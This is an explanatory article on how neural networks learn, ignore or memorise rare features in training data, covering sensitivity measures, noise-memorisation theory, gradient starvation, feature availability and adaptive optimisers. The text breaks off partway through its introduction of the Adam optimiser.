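# Rare features in training data and how repetition changes a model's sensitivity to them

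## What is a rare feature, and how is a model's sensitivity to it measured?

A machine-learning model is a function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are fitted to a collection of examples. Some properties appear in nearly all of those examples and others in only a handful, and it is hard to predict how the trained model will treat the rare ones. The model sometimes ignores them, but a single example can also be enough to affect its behavior.

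Suppose a neural network is trained to decide whether a photograph shows a cow, using 10,000 photographs with a cow and 10,000 without. The cow faces right in 9,990 of the cow photographs and left in the other ten. These numbers are made up, but the example comes from *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, in which Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) point out that a network could learn to detect right-facing cows and then memorize the few left-facing pictures.

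A feature is a property of an input that a model could use for its prediction, such as the pixel pattern of a left-facing cow. Each of the ten pictures with that pattern is an occurrence of the feature. The feature's count is 10, and its share, the count divided by the size of the training set, is 10 in 20,000, or 0.05%. Training usually goes through the set many times, and each processing of one of the ten pictures is an exposure, so ten passes give ten occurrences and a hundred exposures. Occurrences and exposures need to be counted separately because training on one picture a hundred times is not the same as training once on each of a hundred different pictures. In experiments on this subject, "rare" means anything from one occurrence to a few hundred, depending on the size of the dataset.

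Researchers have not settled on one definition of a feature, as Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) observe in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) give a workable definition of a feature as the result of applying some function to the input, such as one that checks whether a sentence contains a certain phrase. This is very broad, so how often a feature occurs depends on how narrowly it is defined. Hartley, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) give the example of a hospital scan with the name JOHN on it in *Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample*. The feature "JOHN" may occur once in the data, while the wider concept "a name in the corner" may occur in thousands of scans or only in that one.

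### What training does with the examples

A network starts from random weights, or from the weights that an earlier round of training (pretraining) left behind. For each picture it computes one number per class, the logit, and a formula with the name softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The loss is a penalty for wrong or hesitant answers. With the usual choice, cross-entropy, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Training tries to lower the average loss over all *n* examples:

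$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a picture and $y_i$ is its label. The training program takes a small batch of pictures and computes the gradient, which is how a small change to each weight would affect the loss on that batch. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The program repeats this with further batches, and one pass through all the pictures is called an epoch.

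Hartley and colleagues use batches of 128 for several of their networks. At that size, one pass over the 20,000 photographs takes 157 steps, and at least 147 of those steps include no left-facing cow. The ten pictures of left-facing cows supply 0.05% of the terms in the average loss, and theories of why training can neglect a rare feature start from this small share.

### Real data are full of rare features

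Words are the easiest features to count. *Zipf's Law for Word Frequencies* (Corral, Boleda and Ferrer-i-Cancho, 2015) reports that James Joyce's *Ulysses* has about 269,000 words and 29,450 distinct word forms. The most frequent form occurs 14,934 times, but 85% of the forms occur five times or fewer, and only 4,377 occur more often. The boundary problem also applies to words. The form "houses" occurs 26 times in the book, while the dictionary word "house" occurs 198 times across all its forms.

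Even very long texts contain many rare words. *Artamène*, a seventeenth-century French novel of 2.1 million words, has 25,161 word forms, and all but 936 of them occur fewer than 200 times. Such figures reflect Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank in the frequency table. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) calls the law a remarkably good approximation for many collections of text. The law implies that halving the frequency roughly quadruples the number of words that occur at that frequency.

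Images look similar, though their features are harder to count because nobody has a dictionary of them. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports that over two-thirds of concepts occur at almost negligible frequencies in the large sets of captioned images used for pretraining. To find features without a list of concepts, Jiang and colleagues trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They extracted the main directions of variation in each network's last internal layer and grouped matching directions across networks into 680 features. A few features appeared in a great many images, followed by a long tail of uncommon ones. The method misses any feature that none of the 20 networks learned, so if anything it understates how many rare features there are.

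### Ignored, unused or memorised

If training goes well, the network recognises left-facing cows it has never processed before. Otherwise, at least three things may have gone wrong, and we can't tell which from the network's score on its own training pictures.

The network may not have learned the feature, in which case nothing it computes depends on the shape of a left-facing cow. It may still get most of the ten pictures right, because cows tend to stand on grass and the network has learned to associate grass with cows. Grass would then be a spurious feature, one that is correlated with the label in the training data but does not cause it.

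Alternatively, the network may represent the feature internally but give it too little weight in the answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a clear case of this with Waterbirds, a dataset of pictures of birds cut out and pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. They trained a network on a version in which every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. Its worst-group accuracy, measured on the subgroup of test pictures where it did worst, was 38.4%. The same network reached 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, which shows that it had already represented the bird's shape but had given the background more weight.

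That network had been pretrained on a large image collection, so it had learned something about birds before the experiment. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on two-part images, with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to classify, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied only on the digit and scored 0% on the worst group, where the halves disagreed. The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the outputs of the last convolutional layer. The probe identified the bottom half with high accuracy for two of the three datasets, but did much less well on the third, where the bottom half showed a car or a truck.

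The features in these experiments were not themselves rare, since every picture contained a bird, or a coat or dress. The training data lacked pictures in which the useful feature and the easy one indicated different labels. The experiments show that a network can represent a feature without relying on it, but they don't show how often this happens with a feature that occurs ten times.

A successful probe does not prove that training put a feature in the network, or that the network uses it. Lampinen and colleagues could read one simple feature, the value of a single input, out of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports places where a probe could recover the count although altering the activity there no longer changed the answer. In other places the probe recovered little, but altering the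 activity flipped the answer. Intervening on the network is a better test of whether it uses a feature. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes amnesic probing, in which researchers delete the information that a probe relies on and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

The third and most misleading possibility is memorisation, where the network gets each of the ten left-facing pictures right because of something peculiar to that picture, such as a fence post in one corner. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) reproduced this with artificial data. Each input contained a core feature that always matched the label, a spurious feature that matched it in 90% of training examples and was easier to learn, and, in one version, a set of random values unique to that example. Without the random values, the model relied on the spurious feature at first,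 then shifted to the core feature to fit the 10% of examples that were exceptions. With the random values, it used those to fit the exceptions instead. Its training loss went to zero, so training no longer pushed it towards the core feature, and it failed on new exceptions.

In trained networks, this kind of memorisation seems to be concentrated in particular neurons. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that disturbing these neurons substantially reduced accuracy on the minority examples but had little effect on the majority.

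The word "memorise" can be confusing in this literature because papers use it differently. Bayat and colleagues use it to mean fitting an example through irrelevant details, so that the network misses the feature. Hartley and colleagues use it for any learning of a feature that occurs once, on the grounds that the network could not have got it from anywhere else. In their sense, a network has memorised a feature if it responds to it. Below, "sensitivity" refers to this response, measured by how much the output changes when someone adds the feature to an input or removes it.

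### Two ways to score sensitivity

Many experiments plant a useless feature in the training data so that the researchers know exactly how many pictures contain it. Such features also occur without planting. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes a face dataset that contained a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier trained on it gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to any picture with a pink background. Researchers can detect such an effect by running the same test picture through the model twice, once unchanged and once with the feature added, and comparing the outputs.

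Write $p_t(x)$ for the probability that the network gives to the target class *t*, the class whose training pictures carried the pattern, and $x^{+}$ for picture *x* with the pattern added. The spurious score of Yang and colleagues is the fraction of test pictures on which this probability rises by more than a threshold:

$$S = \text{fraction of test pictures with } p_t(x^{+}) - p_t(x) > \frac{1}{\text{number of classes}}$$

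The threshold, which is 0.1 for ten classes, keeps numerical noise out of the score. Yang and colleagues reached similar conclusions with other thresholds. They chose a fraction over an average because they did not know in advance how a network's probabilities scale, and an average might change in ways that nobody could explain.

Hartley and colleagues do take the average. Their M score is the mean rise over pictures that carry the target label already:

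$$M = \text{mean of } \big[\,p_t(x^{+}) - p_t(x)\,\big] \text{ over pictures with label } t$$

The measure runs from −1 to 1, and the paper counts a network as having memorised the feature if a one-tailed t-test finds the rise significant at the 5% level. The paper argues that outliers cannot distort the mean much, since softmax keeps every probability between 0 and 1. It also offers versions for an outsider who does not know the label, which compute the mean for every class and keep the largest.

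The 2022 and 2023 M scores are different quantities, so the date matters when someone quotes one. *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks* (Hartley and Tsaftaris, 2022) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It subtracts the average shift caused by random patches from the shift caused by the planted patch. This is a useful control because some patches change the output of a network that was never trained on them. The 2023 formula has no such term, so Yang and colleagues also score networks trained with zero occurrences of the feature.

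This table uses invented numbers for five test pictures to show how the scores behave. The task has ten classes, and the pattern occurs 10 times in one network's training data and 100 times in the other's. For simplicity, both networks give the same probabilities on the clean pictures.

| Picture | True class | Clean | With pattern, 10 occurrences | Rise | With pattern, 100 occurrences | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
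| 1 | target | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 2 | target | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 3 | other | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 4 | other | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 5 | other | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

For the network with 10 occurrences, pictures 2, 3 and 5 pass the threshold of 0.1, so the spurious score is 3/5, or 0.6. The M score uses only pictures 1 and 2 and is (0.04 + 0.26)/2 = 0.15. For the network with 100 occurrences, the spurious score is also 0.6, and the M score is 0.175.

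### How a ceiling flattens the curve

When the number of occurrences went from 10 to 100, the mean rise over all five pictures went from 0.25 to 0.46, and picture 3's probability of being the target class went from about one half to almost 1. The spurious scores changed little or not at all, because once a picture has passed the threshold, no further change in it can raise the score. A response curve, which plots sensitivity against the number of occurrences, would therefore look flat between 10 and 100 if its vertical axis were the spurious score.

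The M score is also limited because pictures with the target label usually have a high probability of that label before anyone adds the pattern. If the clean probabilities average 0.825, as they do for pictures 1 and 2, M cannot exceed 0.175, which the network with 100 occurrences already reaches. A very accurate network, with a clean average of 0.98, could not score above 0.02 however strongly it reacted to the pattern. M scores from an easy dataset and a hard one are therefore not comparable without adjustment. The spurious score has a milder version of the same problem. Picture 1 starts at 0.95 and cannot rise by 0.1, so the highest possible score on these five pictures is 0.8.

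Linear models are the extreme case. Adding a fixed pattern shifts a linear model's output by the same amount for every input, so either every test picture passes the threshold or none does. Yang and colleagues note that the spurious score is always 0 or 1 in their theoretical model, so they analyse the raw difference in output instead. A steadily growing response would appear in the spurious score as a single jump from 0 to 1.

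Probabilities distort the high end of the curve because they are compressed near 1. Log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), have no upper limit. In log-odds, picture 3 starts at −3.9 and reaches 0.2 with 10 occurrences and 3.9 with 100. If more occurrences raised its probability to 0.999, the probability would gain only 0.019, while the log-odds would gain another 3. The threshold distorts the low end of the curve. Picture 4 responds to the pattern by 0.07 and then 0.08, but the spurious score counts this as no response. The way sensitivity is measured may therefore explain much of the shape of a curve that stays at zero, rises sharply and then levels off. Plotting the log-odds alongside it is an easy way to check.

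## Why can training leave a rare feature unlearned?

The simplest model of a rare feature has one weight. Let the input $x$ be 1 in examples that contain the feature and 0 in all others, and let the correct output $y$ be 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. The model outputs $wx$. With the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}(wx-y)^2$, the gradient is $w-1$ on an example with the feature and zero on every other example, so the weight moves only during exposures. If the step size is $r$, each exposure takes the weight a fraction $r$ of the remaining way to its target. Starting from zero, after $k$ occurrences and $E$ passes it has covered this fraction of the distance:

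$$1-(1-r)^{kE}$$

With $r = 0.01$ and ten passes, one occurrence covers about 10% of the distance, ten occurrences cover 63%, and a hundred cover more than 99.99%.

This response curve levels off at high counts because the weight has reached its final value. It has no cutoff at low counts. Only the product $kE$ matters, so a single occurrence teaches the feature as well as a hundred if training makes a hundred times as many passes. In this model, a rare feature takes longer to learn, but training always learns it with enough passes.

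For training to miss the feature, the gradient has to disappear before the weight reaches its target value. That cannot happen in this simplified case, because the error on an example with the feature depends only on this weight. In a real network, the error on a picture depends on everything in the picture. The network might classify the picture correctly using a peculiarity of that picture or a more common feature that also appears in it. The error then shrinks, and so does the gradient on the weights that would have detected the rare feature.

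### Memorised noise

Shen and colleagues, whose left-facing cows served as the example above, worked out what happens with peculiarities. Their artificial inputs consist of several patches, each a list of $d$ numbers, and the label $y$ is +1 or −1. One patch contains one of $K$ true features. Feature $k$ is a vector $v_k$ of length 1, at right angles to all the others, and it appears with the sign of the label, as $y v_k$. Its share of the examples is $\rho_k$. Another patch contains a random noise vector $\xi$ of length about $\sigma$, drawn afresh for each example. The noise carries no information about the label, but it is different every time, so a network can use it as a fingerprint. (The remaining patches contain weak features with the wrong sign. They matter for a comparison with linear models and drop out of the argument here.)

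The network has two layers. It multiplies every patch by a weight vector $w$, applies a function $\psi$ to each result, and adds up the outputs. It has several weight vectors, but one is enough to follow the argument. For small positive $z$, $\psi(z) = z^q/q$ with $q$ at least 3, which makes the function very flat near zero. Above 1 it is a straight line. Training starts from small random weights of size $\sigma_0$ and runs gradient descent on the whole dataset at every step, with binary cross-entropy as the loss.

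The network has learned feature $k$ once $g = w \cdot v_k$ has grown from about $\sigma_0$ to about 1. Only the examples with feature $k$ push $w$ towards $v_k$. They make up a fraction $\rho_k$ of the average loss, and each pushes in proportion to the slope of $\psi$, which is $g^{q-1}$. Leaving out constants:

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = \rho_k\, g^{q-1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T_{\text{feature}} \approx \frac{1}{\sigma_0^{\,q-2}\,\rho_k}$$

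Halving the share doubles the time.

Now take a single training example and let $h = y\,(w \cdot \xi)$ be the network's response to its noise. Only this example pushes $w$ towards its own noise, so $1/n$ takes the place of $\rho_k$. The length of the noise vector helps in two ways, because $h$ starts at about $\sigma_0\sigma$ instead of $\sigma_0$, and each push carries an extra factor of $\sigma^2$:

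$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\, h^{q-1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T_{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{n}{\sigma_0^{\,q-2}\,\sigma^q}$$

The network fits the example through its noise first if $T_{\text{noise}}$ is much smaller than $T_{\text{feature}}$. The starting size $\sigma_0$ cancels, and the condition becomes

$$\rho_k \ll \frac{\sigma^q}{n}$$

Suppose one feature occurs in 10,000 of 20,000 examples and another in ten, with $\sigma = 4$ and $q = 3$. Ignoring common factors, the network learns the common feature in time 2, the noise in about 312, and the rare feature in 2,000. Because growth starts slowly, the network's response to the rare feature has risen by less than a fifth by the time it has learned the noise. From then on, it classifies the ten examples with the rare feature correctly, and each one's contribution to the gradient is proportional to the probability the network still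 gives the wrong label. When that probability has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.01, the network learns the rare feature fifty times more slowly.

Networks that start from small weights typically learn features suddenly, after long waits. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes training in two-layer networks as a series of plateaus in the loss, each ending in a drop when the network learns another feature.

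### The cutoff is a count

Multiplying both sides of the condition by $n$ gives $n\rho_k \ll \sigma^q$. The left side is the number of times the feature occurs, and the right side does not depend on the size of the dataset. With $\sigma = 4$ and $q = 3$, the cutoff is around 64 occurrences, constants aside, whether the dataset has ten thousand examples or a million. Adding examples without the rare feature dilutes the feature and each single example's noise by the same factor, so the network still fits the feature and the noise in the same order.

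Linear methods behave differently. Shen and colleagues consider a simple estimator that sums the patches of each example, multiplies the sum by the label and averages over the dataset. Feature $k$ has weight $\rho_k$ in this average. The noise vectors point in random directions and mostly cancel, so they contribute only about $\sigma^2/\sqrt{nd}$ on a new example. The estimator has learned the feature if $\rho_k$ is larger than that, which means the feature must occur more than $\sigma^2\sqrt{n/d}$ times. This number does grow with the dataset, as the square root of $n$.

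The following figures use $q = 3$ and patches of $d = 10^{14}$ numbers.

| Noise length σ | Examples n | Network's cutoff, in occurrences | Linear estimator's cutoff, in occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 64 | 0.00016 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 64 | 0.0016 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 100 |

With weak noise, the linear estimator learns any feature that occurs even once, while the network needs dozens of occurrences. With very strong noise, the network would need more occurrences than the dataset has examples, while the estimator needs only ten or a hundred. The network does worse because its activation function raises the advantage of a long noise vector to the power $q$. The comparison is a little unfair to the network, because Shen and colleagues built the estimator for this kind of data and say it may be meaningless elsewhere.

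The value of $d$ is unrealistically large because the derivation ignores the small overlaps between the noise vectors of different examples. To justify this, Shen and colleagues require $d$ to be much larger than $n^2$, so a million examples would need patches of far more than a trillion numbers. They think $d$ much larger than $n$ would probably be enough, but they did not prove it.

Their theorem covers two-layer networks with the special activation function and a small number of weight vectors. When such a network first classifies every training example correctly by a clear margin, it still does little better than guess on new examples with a rare feature. The paper gives one set of parameters that meets all the assumptions, each as a power of $d$. For $d$ = 10 billion, this works out at about 2,000 examples, four features and noise of length 10. One feature occurs in half of the examples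 and each of the other three in about 330. The cutoff for rarity is 1,000, so a feature in one example out of six counts as rare. Whether a feature is rare depends on how its count compares with the noise, and $\sigma$ can't be read directly from a real dataset such as a collection of photographs.

### Does longer training help?

The theorem covers training only until the network fits its training set, and Shen and colleagues say explicitly that longer training might still teach the network its rare features. Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, closed most of this gap for a similar model. They prove that a network trained without augmentation stays at chance on new examples with a rare feature from the time it fits the training set until the end of the period they analyze. The number of steps in that period can be any chosen power of $d$, divided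 by the step size.

Their network has only two neurons, and its activation function has a positive slope everywhere. The network learns a feature at a speed proportional to the number of examples that contain the feature, and it memorises noise at a speed proportional to the squared length of the noise vector. The cutoff is therefore again a number of examples, with an exponent of 2 in place of $q$.

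Oh and Yun also ran a simulation with 300 examples and patches of 2,000 numbers. For each label, one feature had a share of 80%, another 15% and a third 5%, or about 120, 22 and 8 examples. The squared length of the strongest noise was about 125. Plain training learned only the most common feature. According to the theorem, such a network would score 100% on its training set and about 90% on new examples, since it guesses on the fifth that lack this feature and gets half of those right. The simulation doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions exactly, and the network learned the most common feature even though 120 is below 125, so the formula can only be a rough guide to the cutoff. The theorem also requires every feature to occur in well over $\sqrt{n}$ examples, so it doesn't cover a feature that occurs once.

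Thresholds also occur outside extremely high dimensions. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) let the number of examples and the dimension grow in proportion, and derive a critical ratio of examples to dimensions above which a class of two-layer networks learns the directions that determine the label. But the label of every example depends on those directions, so the threshold applies to the size of the dataset, not to the number of times a rare feature appears in it.

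### When one occurrence is enough

Without the noise patch, the result can reverse. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) studies a linear model. The label is a weighted sum of the features present, possibly plus random error. Each example has only a few of a very large number of features, and feature frequencies fall off as a power law. Among the solutions that fit the data as well as possible, training finds the one with the smallest weights.

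This model recovers all features that occur more than a modest number of times (a power of the logarithm of the dimension), along with many that occur exactly once. It can do this because most examples contain at most one very rare feature. Once the model has learned what the common features contribute to the label, it can attribute the remainder to the rare one. If an example contained two features that occur nowhere else, the data would not distinguish their contributions, and the model would assign half of the remainder to each. Errors in the label also become part of the estimate. For a test example that combines $t$ features seen once each, the theorem bounds the expected squared error by $t$ times the variance of the label errors.

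Zhou and colleagues found something similar in neural networks that add up handwritten digits in three images. They inserted characters from other alphabets, and each character appeared once in training. Networks that processed each image separately correctly predicted sums that included two of these characters, provided they had memorised the training data. They did much worse at this when trained with strong weight decay, which keeps weights small and here prevented memorisation.

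So memorising an example stops the model from learning the rare feature in Shen and colleagues' theory, but is how the model learns it in Zhou and colleagues' theory. The results differ because of what else the examples contain. In Shen and colleagues' data, every example has a private noise vector that the model can use to fit the label faster than it can with the feature. The only private part of an example in Zhou and colleagues' data is the rare feature itself.

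Real data probably fall somewhere in between, since the peculiarities of a picture are not pure noise. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) makes the statistics of the noise depend on the class. Memorising the noise of unusual examples then helps the network with new unusual examples, because their noise has something in common. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) instead defines a rare example mainly as an atypical one, such as a strangely written 3, whose patterns don't line up with the shared feature of its class. Under that definition, the network has to rely on memorised patterns, and counting occurrences does not capture what makes an example rare.

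### Gradient starvation

In Shen and colleagues' model, each example has exactly one true feature, so learning a common feature doesn't help with examples that contain a rare one. In a real photograph, though, a left-facing cow may well stand on grass, which is a spurious feature. The paper sketches an argument, without a full proof, that the network learns a spurious feature at a speed set by the difference between the feature's shares in the two classes. If grass is in 70% of the cow pictures and 30% of the others, the network will learn it hundreds of times faster than a pattern with a share of 0.05%.

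Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the name gradient starvation for what happens next. Suppose every example of a class contains a common feature, a fraction $\lambda$ of them also contain a rare one, and neither occurs in the other class. Let $a$ and $b$ be the log-odds in favour of the class that the common and the rare feature contribute. In a simplified version of their equations, with one weight for each feature:

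$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{1-\lambda}{1+e^{a}} + \frac{\lambda}{1+e^{a+b}} \qquad\qquad \frac{db}{dt} = \frac{\lambda}{1+e^{a+b}}$$

Only examples that contain the rare feature increase $b$, and $a$ appears in the denominator of $b$'s growth rate, so the network learns the rare feature more slowly as it learns the common one. Comparing the two equations shows that $a$ always grows at least $1/\lambda$ times as fast as $b$, so if both start at zero, $b$ can never exceed $\lambda a$.

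Tachet des Combes and colleagues calculated how confident a network can be about an input with only the rare feature if training stops when the network reaches a given confidence on every training example of the class.

| Share of the class with the rare feature | Training stops at 99% | Training stops at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | at most 91% | at most 99% |
| 20% | at most 71% | at most 86% |
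| 10% | at most 61% | at most 72% |
| 1% | at most 51% | at most 52% |

When 1% of examples contain the rare feature, the network performs close to chance on it, even though the feature perfectly predicts the class. If the same 1% of examples contained the rare feature without the common one, $a$ would disappear from the second of the simplified equations. By the time the network's confidence reached 99.99% on the common feature, it would be about 99% on the rare one. Nearly all of the damage therefore comes from starvation, which occurs because the rare feature appears alongside the common one, rather than from a lack of exposures.

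In principle, the network would eventually learn the starved feature, because the feature's log-odds keep rising. But by the time the network reached 90% confidence on this rare feature, its probability of error on the common one would have to be below one in $10^{95}$, which no training run achieves.

In the same paper, Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened all the dog photographs in a training set, darkened all the cat photographs and trained a standard network on them. The network scored 100% on new pictures altered in the same way but 43.2% on unaltered ones, a little worse than chance. They attribute this to frequency, because any particular whisker or ear shape is much rarer than the brightness change, which affects every picture. But brightness is also far easier to detect than an ear, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

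Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues give a more general definition in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). They assign each feature a strength, which combines how large it is in the inputs and how closely it correlates with the label across the dataset. One feature starves another if increasing the first's strength lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens whenever two features of unequal strength are coupled, meaning they share examples. The proof assumes two classes, two features and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the result is limited to the response at the end of training and does not show the gradients shrinking along the way.

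A small change in the training data can lead a network to largely ignore a feature it would otherwise use. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on two crescent-shaped groups of points in a plane. When the groups interlocked, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the groups were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just barely separate them, the network used almost only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, several standard forms of regularisation and a switch to the optimiser Adam did not change this.

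Their test on face photographs is the most relevant to rare features. The network had to tell blond from dark hair in 162,000 pictures of celebrities, of which only 1,387, or 0.85%, showed blond men. A standard network scored 94.6% on average but 40.4% on blond men. Under the one-weight model, 1,387 occurrences would be plenty. Blond hair itself was common, but most of the blond people were women, so the network could get most pictures right from signs of gender. Pictures of blond men, which would have exposed this reliance on gender, were rare.

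Pezeshki and colleagues then added a penalty on large logits, which stops the network from becoming extremely confident through one feature and so leaves some gradient for learning the others. Accuracy on blond men rose to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell to 91.6%. The improvement is good evidence for the mechanism because the penalty uses no information about which pictures show blond men. However, its size depends partly on tuning, since their version of the penalty had four settings to tune, two for each class.

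Starvation can also be useful. If the common feature is also reliable on new data, learning that ends early keeps the network from fitting quirks of individual examples. Both papers suggest that this is part of why large networks generalise at all.

*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies the same idea to transformers, the standard architecture for language models. It argues that syntactic patterns dominate the gradient while the model learns semantic ones slowly. It approximates the loss near its minimum by a quadratic bowl that is steep in the syntactic directions and shallow in the semantic ones. But in an exact quadratic bowl, gradient descent moves along each of these directions independently, as in the one-weight example. The approximation therefore explains why progress is slow in the shallow directions, but it doesn't show that learning syntax reduces the gradient for semantics.

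### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's predictivity from its availability, which Pezeshki and colleagues combine in their definition of strength. Predictivity is how often a feature indicates the correct label. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input, for instance because it is large or takes up many pixels.

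The researchers generated inputs from two hidden features, a core feature that indicated the correct label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was at most as reliable. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger number, then compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier, which weights both features according to their reliability. When the features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. With the shortcut 64 times as large, they relied on it too heavily even though it was right only 85% of the time. The bias toward the more available feature was stronger in deeper networks and small in linear models.

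Hermann and colleagues also prove, for very wide two-layer networks and using several approximations, that linear networks have no bias towards available features and that networks with the common ReLU activation do. The proven effect is faint, appearing only in the ninth derivative of their measure of sensitivity, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem. In one experiment, an image network classified pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. It relied more on the larger shape even when that shape's colour was less reliable. In the Waterbirds pictures, shrinking the background or removing its colour made networks rely more on the bird.

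How available a feature is may be settled before training. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images where two properties, such as colour and shape, both predicted the label perfectly. The networks mainly represented the property that a simple classifier could read more easily from the untrained network. This was colour when the properties were colour and shape, and shape when they were shape and texture. Sometimes the other property was harder to read after training than before.

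Both features were present in every input in these experiments, so neither was rare. The distinction still explains why training so easily leaves rare features unlearned. A feature that occurs in ten of 20,000 examples may be completely reliable in those ten, but its predictivity over the whole dataset is almost nil, because a classifier that used it and guessed on the rest would score 50.025%.

High availability can make up for rarity. In Shen and colleagues' equations, the network learns a longer feature vector faster, just as it does a longer noise vector. With $q = 3$, doubling the feature vector's length would make the network learn it eight times as fast, and the cutoff in the earlier example would drop from 64 occurrences to 8. A large, high-contrast pattern may therefore need far fewer occurrences than a subtle one, and no single count works as the cutoff for all features in a dataset.

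### Frequent features turn up in more networks

If frequency matters in practice as it does in these models, separately trained networks should learn the same common features but differ in which rare ones they learn. We can check this roughly using the 680 features that Jiang and colleagues extracted from 20 networks, each trained on its own random selection of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. The number of networks that learned a feature rose at least linearly with the number of images containing it. Jiang and colleagues suggest treating training as a lottery in which a feature's chance of selection is proportional to its frequency. Images on which the networks were less confident also tended to contain more of the uncommon features.

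The 680 features came from 1,000 directions, 50 for each network, so more than half of the features must have appeared in only one network. Networks respond to uncommon features in far fewer images after training than before it, and most of this decline happens within the first epoch.

Part of the correlation may come from the method. An image counts as containing a feature if any network that shares the feature responds strongly enough, so a feature found by fifteen networks has fifteen chances to be counted in each image instead of one. Jiang and colleagues also make no claim about the mechanism, and their count of images does not control for availability. A large patch of blue sky, for example, is both common and easy to detect. To isolate the effect of frequency, researchers have to plant the same feature in different numbers of training examples.

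## Do the optimiser and numerical precision change how many occurrences are needed?

The theories above assume plain gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient on every weight by the same step size. Developers usually train language models with Adam. Adam is an optimiser, a rule for turning gradients into weight changes, and it can move the weights of a rare feature much further at each exposure than plain gradient descent does. The precision of the computer's arithmetic also affects how much a model learns from one exposure.

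Suppose one feature occurs in half of all examples and another in 0.01% of them, and each has its own weight, as in the one-weight model. No single step size suits both weights, because the average gradient on a weight is proportional to its feature's share, so the two gradients start at 0.5 and 0.0001. A step size of 2 takes the first weight to its target in one step, and a step size above 4 makes it overshoot by more each step. At a step size of 2, the second weight covers only 0.02% of the remaining distance to its target per step, so it needs about 11,500 steps to cover 90% of the distance.

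### AdaGrad and Adam

Duchi, Hazan and Singer (2011), in *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization*, proposed giving each weight its own step size. Their method, AdaGrad, divides each new gradient $g_t$ by the root of the sum of all squared gradients on that weight so far:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{g_t}{\sqrt{g_1^2 + g_2^2 + \dots + g_t^2}}$$

Suppose training processes 10,000 examples one at a time. The frequent feature appears in 5,000 of them and the rare feature in one, and every exposure gives a gradient of size 1. By its last exposure, the frequent feature's step has shrunk to $\eta/\sqrt{5000}$, or 0.014η, while the rare feature's only exposure gives a full step of η. Over the whole pass, the frequent weight moves about 140 times as far as the rare one, compared with 5,000 times as far under plain gradient descent.

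Duchi and colleagues give an example in which AdaGrad learns each rare feature from one exposure. Every input contains a single feature, and a long run of early inputs all contain the same one. By the time the other features appear, gradient descent with a steadily shrinking step size takes steps no larger than some small number ε, so it needs at least 1/ε exposures to learn each one. AdaGrad's advantage here depends on that shrinking schedule, which is a standard choice for such problems. With a constant step size of 1, gradient descent would also learn each feature from one exposure.

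Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*, replaces the sum with running averages, so that old gradients gradually stop counting:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2 \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

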